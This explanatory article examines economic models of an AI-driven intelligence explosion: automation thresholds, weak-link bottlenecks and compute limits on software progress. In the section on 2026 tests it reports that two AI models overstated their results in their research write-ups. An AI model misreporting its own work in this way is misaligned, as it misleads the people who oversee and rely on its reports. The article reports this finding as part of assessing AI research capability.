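| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | no share is enough |

These thresholds are low because chip research provides two thirds of the total weight. If AI did the same share of the research in each of the other three sectors and none of the chip research, the threshold would be 40 percent instead of 13.

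The returns to software research, which get most of the attention in debates about an intelligence explosion, matter less when automation is broad. If these returns range from 0.4 to 3.6, as in Davidson and Houlden, instead of being set to 1, the threshold for all four sectors only falls from 14 to 10 percent across the range. If only software research is automated, an explosion is impossible at the low end of the range and requires automating 28 percent of that research at the high end.

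The rH of 5 for chips therefore deserves the most scrutiny. Trammell and Korinek point out that it is correct only if the chip industry did not benefit from research in other industries, but chipmakers have depended on advances in optics, chemistry and materials. If the industry's own research accounted for only half of the improvement in chips, rH would be about 2.5. AI would then have to do 20 percent of the tasks in all four sectors, or 40 percent in chip research alone.

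For decades, engineers have used each generation of computers to help design the next, yet Moore's Law stayed roughly exponential, which is another reason for caution. If the model is right, either computers did well under a fifth of chip research during that time, or the returns to chip research are lower than 5. A σ below 1 would also explain why growth did not explode, since the remaining human tasks would then have held back progress.

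### How long the explosion takes

The condition determines whether growth explodes in the model, but not when. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran simulations based on recent trends in AI progress. The table adds the loop gain that follows from their weights.

| AI's share of tasks | Loop gain | Years until growth is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
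| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the dates for 15 and 20 percent.)

Fully automating software research brings the loop gain to about 1, the threshold for explosive growth, so a little automation anywhere else is enough to pass it. In the first simulation, automating 5 percent of chip research adds 0.25 to the loop gain, while automating 5 percent of general research and 5 percent of production adds less than 0.08 in total.

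That simulation reaches infinity sooner than the one with 20 percent everywhere, even though its loop gain is lower. The loop gain measures the eventual size of the response to more AI labor, but not its speed. Software already improves faster than chips or the capital stock, so a loop that runs mainly through software completes each round sooner. Predicting a date therefore requires knowing each sector's current rate of improvement as well as its returns to research.

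These dates are unreliable, partly because each simulation holds the automated shares constant. In practice, better AI would take over more tasks, so the explosion would come sooner than in a simulation with the same starting shares. But those starting shares may be hard to reach. Twenty percent automation in every sector includes automating a fifth of the human work in production, and much of that work is physical.

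The simulated growth also implies implausibly high investment rates. A lower but constant rate would postpone the explosion without changing the threshold. If investment fell steadily as a share of output, capital would no longer keep up with output, and the feedback through general research and production would weaken.

The simulations also keep σ at 1, so no human task becomes a bottleneck, however much AI labor there is. When Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks, the explosion still occurs if automation advances fast enough.

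### Has Anthropic already passed the threshold?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That share may exceed the thresholds of 13 percent for all sectors and 20 percent for chip research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the estimate along with the company's other measures. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

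But the 26 percent figure is mostly about software research, and the thresholds of 13, 17 and 20 percent all depend on automating chip research too. Even if fS were 0.26 across the AI industry, it would add only 0.26 to a loop gain that has to exceed 1. To reach that threshold, AI would also have to do about 15 percent of chip research, or 11 percent of the tasks in each of the other three sectors.

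Leading a piece of work is also different from doing all the tasks in it. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and AI has not taken over that supervision. Conversely, Claude may write most of the code for a project that a person leads, which adds to f but not to the 26 percent. The true automated share could therefore be higher or lower than 26 percent.

AI's share of the work can also rise without any change in f. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks and people put 10 hours into each. Claude takes over one task and, because its labor is cheap, does the equivalent of 30 hours on it. Claude now does 30 of the 120 hours, or 25 percent of the work, but only one of the ten tasks, so f is 10 percent. If its labor became cheaper and it did 300 hours, its share of the work would be 77 percent, and f would remain at 10 percent.

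The share of spending avoids this problem at σ = 1, because a lower price and a larger quantity cancel out. To estimate fS, a company could divide the cost of running its AI researchers by that cost plus the pay of its human researchers. It would have to separate the computing power that runs AI researchers from what it uses for experiments and for serving customers. Sufficiently detailed figures on how the company allocates its computing power could help with this.

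The 26 percent figure is also uncertain because Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor measures like this one. If the rise since February is even roughly right, simulations that hold the automated share constant for 6 to 16 years omit much of what is changing.

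## What if some research tasks still need people?

The thresholds for partial automation assume that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks that still need people can hold research back. Suppose every project needs a person to check the results. Once there are more results than people can check, additional AI labor adds almost nothing.

Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved it.

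### A finite gain from unlimited AI labor

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines do an unlimited amount of work on some tasks while the work on all other tasks stays the same. (Jones is again Charles Jones, and Christopher Tonetti is his colleague at Stanford.) In the usual formula for two inputs, let M be the work on the automated tasks and H the work on the rest, with weights a and b:

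output = [a · M^((σ−1)/σ) + b · H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

1. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At σ = 0.5 it is −1, so the first term is a/M. As M grows without limit, this term shrinks to zero.
2. Only the second term remains. If each input earns what it adds to output, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of costs. Let s be the automated tasks' share of costs before the change. The sum then falls to 1 − s times its original value.
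3. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), which is also negative, so a smaller sum means more output. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies this formula to research, where the output is R, the research input in the idea production function.

| Cost share of the automated tasks | Gain at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | unlimited |
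| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | unlimited |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | unlimited |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million | unlimited |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited free AI labor on 90 percent of research would raise research input only 2.7-fold. With the economy-wide r of one third, that would eventually raise technology by 39 percent. This is a level effect, so it cannot by itself produce an explosion.

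Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If half of all labor is cognitive, unlimited AI labor on cognitive tasks would affect a third of output and raise total output by about 19 percent (they report 18 percent).

The result is very sensitive to σ. In a January 2026 version of the work, Jones and Tonetti found that the same automation of cognitive tasks raised output by 50 percent with σ = 0.5. According to Conversable Economist, AI replaces half of all inputs instead of a third in Jones's later journal article, but output rises by only 19 percent. That matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

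The formula also leaves out the benefit of moving people to the remaining tasks. If people do all of the research at first, spread evenly over the tasks, moving them multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − s), for a total of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)). Automating half of research then raises research input by a factor of 2.7 at σ = 0.3 and 4 at σ = 0.5. Automating 90 percent raises it by a factor of 27 or 100. These gains are still finite but large, provided that the researchers who move are as good at their new tasks as the people already doing them.

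### Why cheap tasks stop mattering

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's time, while factories need ever fewer workers to make the same goods. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to goods. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, and Aghion and colleagues apply it to automation. When machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks they cannot do. Further progress on the cheap tasks then adds little, and growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

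Computers fit this pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If σ were above 1, firms would have bought so much more computing power as prices fell that this share would have risen.

A σ below 1 also helps explain why a century of automation did not speed up growth. Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, but improving the machines lowers it by making the tasks they already do cheaper. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and X. Liu with showing that these two effects can balance, so growth and machines' share both stay steady while automation continues.

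Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, applied the argument to research itself in 2025. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes his view that if some research steps are hard to improve, they become bottlenecks that limit how much AI adds to the production of ideas. His analysis also uses the automated tasks' share of costs, so a research budget can be used to roughly estimate the possible gain. A laboratory that spends half its budget on work AI could do can gain at most the amount in the 50 percent row, unless it moves people to the remaining tasks.

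The choice of σ = 0.3 comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers in production. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds on σ because they include firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines, whereas σ measures only how well more of one task makes up for less of another. But research may differ from production, and at a cost share of 90 percent, the gain is 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3 and 1,000-fold if σ is 0.75.

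### Measuring automation with a language model

Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had advanced to project it forward, but no statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines do. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, then used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

They first had the model list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, such as attaching tires or managing a factory. Each task had to have existed around 1950 and be something people could do in principle. The model then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in various years, including partial shares such as 35 percent. Averaged over all tasks, the automated share of private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human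 tasks each year, compared with 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

From this rate, Jones and Tonetti infer how much faster machines improve than people:

1. Output per worker in private business, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, a 1.7 percent fall in the number of human tasks raises this measure by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent.
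3. That leaves −0.1 percent a year for everything else, including people getting better at the tasks they still do.
4. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, 1.3 points more than the remainder in step 3. Only the improvement of machines is left to explain the difference, and machines received about 35 percent of income. They must therefore have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people, before rounding.

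The result is a lower bound if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. In the other sectors the lead ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in the computer industry.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had improved at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Growth depended on automating new tasks, because the remaining weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the old ones.

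The calculation depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate is half its estimate, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. But even consistent answers could share a bias, for example if historical sources describe new machines more often than the work people still did by hand.

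### Projecting past automation forward

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, new ideas make machines more productive, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Automation raises output, and part of the gain pays for more research, as in the spending loop. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, so r is one third.

They run the model with two rates of improvement. In one projection, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. For each projection, they consider three possibilities for the last human tasks.

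| Tasks that still need people in the long run | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks, forever | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |
| Fewer and fewer, but never none | growth rises toward 19% a year | infinite income by about 2060 |
| None after some date | infinite income, in the distant future | infinite income by about 2060 |

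With the historical lead, growth in income per person rises only from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three paths are so similar for the next 75 years that observers could not tell which one the economy was on.

If all machines improve like computers, annual growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The three paths then separate within decades. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

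The middle row of the table turns on whether the loop gain is above 1. For this model, Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that uses the automation rate x, the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

loop gain ≈ (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

The 0.5 is the assumed yearly improvement of people, in percent, and the 3 is total economic growth, including population growth.

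| σ | Loop gain if x is 1.7%, as in private business | Loop gain if x is 4%, as in computers | x needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.1 | 1.75% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.25% |

The historical automation rate of 1.7 percent is almost exactly at the threshold for σ = 0.3, which is why the long-run results have changed so much between versions. In January, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti calculated a loop gain of 1.40, so growth exploded even if people always kept a few tasks. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, and a more exact calculation gave a loop gain of 0.95. Growth no longer exploded in this case, although the history of automation was the same.

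The near-term results changed less. The January results put output in 2060 at 19 percent above its trend, and the March results put income at 13 percent above. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) shows growth reaching 13 percent if all machines improve like computers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on a later version of the paper, Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches this rate in 2040 and that σ is now 0.2.

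In this model, research uses the economy's general output rather than its own set of tasks, so it is exactly as hard to automate as everything else. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and comforting a patient with dementia, but none of these is part of software research. If AI takes over research faster than such work, the model understates how quickly ideas would come, though weak links in production would still limit how much ideas raise output.

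### How fast the human tasks have to shrink

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't necessarily prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Each time AI takes over another task, people can concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain, which raises the limit they impose on research. Whether growth explodes depends on how fast this limit rises compared with AI labor.

The software loop, where the number of chips and human researchers is constant, is the simplest case. Tadepalli's version of the condition follows from the gain formula with people moving between tasks:

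1. Let h be the share of research tasks that still need people, and L the number of human researchers. Even with unlimited AI labor on all other tasks, research input cannot exceed L · (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 this limit is L/h², so halving the human share raises it fourfold.
2. Suppose that whenever AI labor grows by 1 percent, the human share of tasks falls by μ percent (μ is the Greek letter mu). The limit then rises by μ/(1 − σ) percent.
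3. Because σ is below 1, whichever grows more slowly, AI labor or the limit, eventually determines the growth of research input. Research input therefore rises by 1 percent or by μ/(1 − σ) percent, whichever is smaller.
4. If μ is at least 1 − σ, people do not hold research back in the long run, and the condition for an explosion is r > 1, the same as under full automation. If μ is smaller, the condition is r · μ/(1 − σ) > 1.

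At σ = 1 the condition was f · r > 1, where f is the automated share. When σ is below 1, μ/(1 − σ) replaces f, so the long-run outcome depends on how fast the human share is falling, not on how small it already is.

Suppose σ is 0.5, λ is 1 and r is 1.5. Growth then explodes if μ is above 1/3, meaning each doubling of software efficiency cuts the human share of tasks by more than 21 percent. In the table below, people start with half of the tasks, and AI at first does as much work as they do. The human share falls by 29 percent per doubling when μ is 0.5 and by 13 percent when μ is 0.2. Growth rates are relative to the start.

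| Software efficiency | Human share, μ = 0.5 | Growth rate | Human share, μ = 0.2 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 8 | 18% | 1.1 | 33% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.8 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 512 | 2.2% | 3.3 | 14% | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 6.5 | 9.5% | 0.21 |

With the faster automation, growth barely changes at first and then comes close to doubling with each 8-fold gain in software, as it does under full automation. Growth explodes even though people always have some tasks left to do. With the slower automation, AI does more than 90 percent of the tasks by the last row, yet growth has fallen by almost 80 percent.

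If AI never takes over a fixed share of research tasks, μ eventually falls to zero and there is no explosion. The boom before then could still be very large. If that share is 5 percent, research input could reach 400 times what the same people would achieve without AI when σ = 0.5, and about 70 times when σ = 0.3.

An explosion requires both more capable AI and more AI labor, so a fast takeover of tasks is not enough either. Tadepalli points out that when AI can do more tasks but its efficiency stays the same, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labor over more tasks.

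### Is AI taking over research fast enough?

To estimate how fast the human share is falling, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the leading models, it has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than a given length falls by the same percentage each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon therefore removes that percentage of the remaining human tasks.

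With σ at 0.61, the estimate for r · μ/(1 − σ) is 3.45 (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22), far above the threshold of 1. The estimate for r is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, growth exploded in 49 percent of the draws, and r was the lower of the two numbers in 80 percent. On these numbers, weak links are therefore a less likely obstacle than diminishing returns to software research.

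This conclusion does not depend much on σ. With the other estimates unchanged, lowering σ to 0.3 would reduce the figure from 3.45 to about 1.9, and lowering σ to 0 would reduce it to about 1.3.

The answer depends on what METR's time horizon measures. Tadepalli's point estimates imply that each doubling of software efficiency removes more than half of the remaining human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's history of private business, removing half of the remaining tasks took about 40 years. AI research may well be much easier to automate than the economy as a whole, but METR's measure could also exaggerate the difference. If AI completes a task only half the time, a laboratory still needs someone to check the result. The measure also requires tasks with a measured human completion time, which is hard to define for work such as deciding what a research team should do next. Tadepalli's model assumes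 that each doubling removes a constant percentage of the remaining tasks, but that percentage would eventually fall if some kinds of work still needed people however long the horizon became.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to using decades of past automation as a guide at all. Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but argues that the last three to five years contain information that data from the last 40 years or more cannot capture. AI might change λ and β by making it easier to combine earlier work and choose promising experiments. Coey was writing about a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper with σ = 0.5, but the objection still applies to the March version because it also relies on historical data.

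Two of Coey's other suggestions would raise the automation rate. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, even though firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand. But an AI worker that can do a task already counts as a kind of machine in this framework. Adding digital workers would matter mainly if they could do tasks that still require people in the model, which is a claim about how fast automation will advance.

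A third suggestion is to let AI make people better at the tasks they keep. In the model, better machines take over tasks but never make people better at the tasks that remain. If a scientist with an AI assistant can judge twice as many results, the weak link gets stronger. When some tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at them, so raising that rate from 0.5 to 2 percent a year would quadruple long-run growth. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build into a working model.

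*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models how the last tasks done by people could be automated. Machines learn from data, and their productivity at newly automated tasks keeps pace with their productivity at tasks they already do. Automation then becomes complete in the limit even though σ is below 1, as long as the returns to additional data do not diminish too quickly.

Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view σ hardly matters, because energy and other physical inputs will soon replace people as the weak links. The argument holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes once the last human task is automated. But the timing depends on METR's trend in software and research tasks extending to physical work, where the post offers much less evidence.

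### Where AI fell short in 2026

Two tests from 2026 suggest which research tasks are still weak links. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published that July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

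On October 7, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a harder test. The models had to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

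This pattern matters more if σ is low. Suppose engineering accounts for half the cost of a research project, and inventing methods and judging results account for the rest. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI engineering would double research input, or quadruple it if the human engineers moved to the other work and were equally good at it. Misleading write-ups could add to the human tasks, since someone has to find the errors, and a laboratory that produces ten times as many reports needs more people to read them.

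Two questions and one training method are a small sample, however, and a failed project does not show how many of its tasks AI could have done with a little human help. The tests also provide little evidence about μ, which depends on how quickly such failures disappear. Epoch AI did test two newer models, which came closer but did not fully solve the task. Both already had information about the human method, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from greater ability.

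## Can more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of computing power?

Even if AI took over every task that now needs people, AI research would still depend on experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and training requires chips. In the software loop the number of chips is fixed, so AI labor can grow a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

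### Thought and experiments as two inputs

Let E be the computing power that runs experiments and M the cognitive labor of AI researchers. With a weight of a on experiments, research input is

R = [a · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ now measures how easily thought replaces experiments. Researchers with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early or try an idea on a smaller model first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens when E is constant and M grows in proportion to software efficiency, S:

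- If σ is above 1, AI labor eventually accounts for nearly all of R, so R grows in proportion to S. Growth explodes if r is above 1, as it would if research needed no experiments.
- If σ is 1, a 1 percent gain in software raises R by only 1 − a percent. The condition becomes (1 − a) · r > 1, so with equal weights r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, R can never exceed E · (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)), and the pace of experiments limits progress. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, unless β is below zero.

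Whitfill and Wu consider a β below zero implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. A laboratory can raise the limit somewhat by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. But if experiments already use half of its chips, this can at most double the number of chips used for experiments.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

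The third case assumes that better software does nothing for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with software:

1. If software becomes S times as efficient, the laboratory has S times as much AI labor and can run S times as many experiments.
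2. In the formula for R, multiplying both inputs by S multiplies R by S, whatever the value of σ.
3. Research input is therefore proportional to S again, and growth explodes if r is above 1.

A low σ is a problem only when one input grows more slowly than the other. Suppose each 1 percent gain in software lets the same chips run k percent more experiments. If σ and k are both below 1, experiments are the slower-growing input, R eventually grows in proportion to S^k, and the condition becomes k · r > 1. At r = 1.5, k must be above two thirds, which means each doubling of software efficiency must let the chips run at least 1.6 times as many experiments.

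The table shows the growth rate of software relative to its starting value, with r = 1.5, λ = 1 and equal weights.

| Software efficiency | σ = 2, k = 0 | σ = 1, k = 0 | σ = 0.5, k = 0 | σ = 0.5, k = 0.5 | Any σ, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 16 |

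With σ at 0.5, the outcome ranges from near-stagnation to an explosion depending on k alone.

There is no strong reason to expect k to be exactly 1. Most experiments involve training models, while AI researchers are models that have already been trained and are being run, and some improvements help only with training or only with running. For example, a better way to store what a model has already read reduces the computing power needed to produce answers but not to train the model. This difference between experiments and AI researchers may shrink as laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning, because those experiments consist largely of running models.

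### How cheap can frontier-scale experiments get?

The answer also depends on what a laboratory does with its efficiency gains. Suppose its chips can train its best model twice a year, and software then becomes ten times as efficient. The laboratory could train the same model twenty times a year, in which case k is 1. Or it could train a much better model twice a year, in which case k is 0 for experiments at the scale of the best model, because the size of those experiments grows as fast as efficiency does.

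A laboratory could spend a while reducing the computation needed to train AI of a fixed ability, and build something more capable later. But Davidson and Houlden expect much less room for reducing the computation needed for a given ability than for raising the ability achieved with a given amount of computation. They point out that nobody will ever train human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output.

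Smaller experiments could also ease the limit set by computing power. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that a fixed ratio of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion. It raises the limit once, and to keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

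Some algorithms work well only at large scale, which makes such predictions hard. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. If past progress depended on such algorithms, part of it came from growing hardware and would stop in a software loop. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow enough in that time to account for much of the measured gain. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

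Forethought also notes that over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-scale experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments had been a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same years, and the added researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

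### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ directly from what AI companies spent. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same, a cost-minimizing company buys 1.4 times as much computing power per researcher if σ is 0.5, and four times as much if σ is 2.

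They estimated σ in two ways. The first uses total research compute as the input. The second uses the number of frontier-scale experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models.

| Data | σ for total research compute | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
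| Better algorithms counted as cheaper compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates in the first row have standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought is useless without extra experiments. The first method therefore implies that AI labor could sustain progress on its own, while the second implies that it could contribute almost nothing.

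Both results come from the same purchases, in which laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. A unit of computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, so its rising share implies a σ above 1. But training runs grew so fast that a single frontier-scale experiment got more expensive relative to wages, so the same rising share implies a σ below 1.

The second estimate depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu knew only for OpenAI in 2024. They took that ratio, one to three, from a press report and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the nearly perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is only weak evidence for the estimate.

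The other data have problems too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips each company used is partly guesswork. All workers count as equally able. The largest uncertainty is which of the two inputs is correct. Whitfill and Wu point out that if total compute were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

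The paper describes the result in the last row of the table as similar to the others, but σ for total compute drops below the critical value of 1, which makes thought and experiments look like complements. The correction behind this result assumes that better algorithms make each chip more useful for experiments, so that effective computing power became cheaper even faster than chip prices suggest. Yet under that assumption k is 1, and the condition for an explosion no longer depends on σ.

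### The argument from factories

Before there were any estimates of σ for AI companies, researchers at Epoch AI used one from manufacturing. Their argument, which Forethought quotes, relies on a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that estimated σ between labor and capital in American factories at 0.7. Epoch's researchers concluded that if AI research is similar, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

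Forethought, assuming equal weights, reconstructs the argument as a claim that there is a limit to how fast software can progress. Writers in this debate usually give the parameter ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ.

| ρ | σ | Fastest possible progress with fixed computing power, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
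| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Most economic estimates of σ lie between 0.45 and 0.87. At those values, the maximum speedup from an unlimited number of AI researchers is somewhere between 2 and 100 times, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ in this range. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 0.89, and one standard error on either side gives a range from 0.79, where the ceiling is 14, to nearly 1, where there is effectively no ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to experiments. At σ = 0.71, lowering that weight from one half to one third would raise the ceiling from 6 to 16.

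Forethought replies that factory estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI labor could grow many thousandfold. They also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or more able. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would advance if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and their median guess was six times. Finally, estimates tend to be higher over longer periods because firms need time to reorganize production around whichever input has become abundant, but AI systems doing research might reorganize in days.

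Forethought also argues that, with unlimited AI labor, a laboratory could optimize every part of its software, run smaller tests and design far better experiments. It therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. But the two sides disagree about the size of the ceiling, so this argument does more to restate an intuition in terms of σ than to support it. The argument about extrapolation is stronger, although it shows only that σ is unknown at such ratios and could be either lower or higher there.

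Forethought also holds that a σ of 0.83 hardly differs from a σ of 1 until AI labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula shows a gap well before that:

| Growth in AI labor | R at σ = 0.71 | R at σ = 0.83 | R at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |

Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year.

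### A model with constant computing power

Since σ describes only how inputs combine at one moment, it can't settle whether growth speeds up. That also depends on how much each idea improves the inputs to the next round of research. At σ = 1, Jones's equation with a constant number of chips becomes

growth of S = constant · S^(k·a·λ + d·(1−a)·λ − β)

Here d is the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in software raises the cognitive labor that the chips supply. Growth explodes if the exponent is above zero. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and equal weights, d has to be above 0.83 if the computing power needed per experiment never falls, but only above 0.33 if it falls half as fast as software improves. There is little historical evidence on d, since no earlier technology did the research that improved it.

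Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by measuring software in units of research capacity, so d is 1 by definition and any uncertainty about it becomes uncertainty about r. Their r is also the return to cognitive labor alone, (1 − a) · λ/β, so one can compare their median of 1.2 directly with 1. They don't model experiments getting cheaper (k is 0), but this doesn't necessarily bias the result. Past software gains also made experiments cheaper, so a β estimated from that period already includes some of the effect.

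### How fast and how far could software go?

Davidson and Houlden use this model to simulate what would happen after AI took over all research at a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. They draw each input at random from a range.

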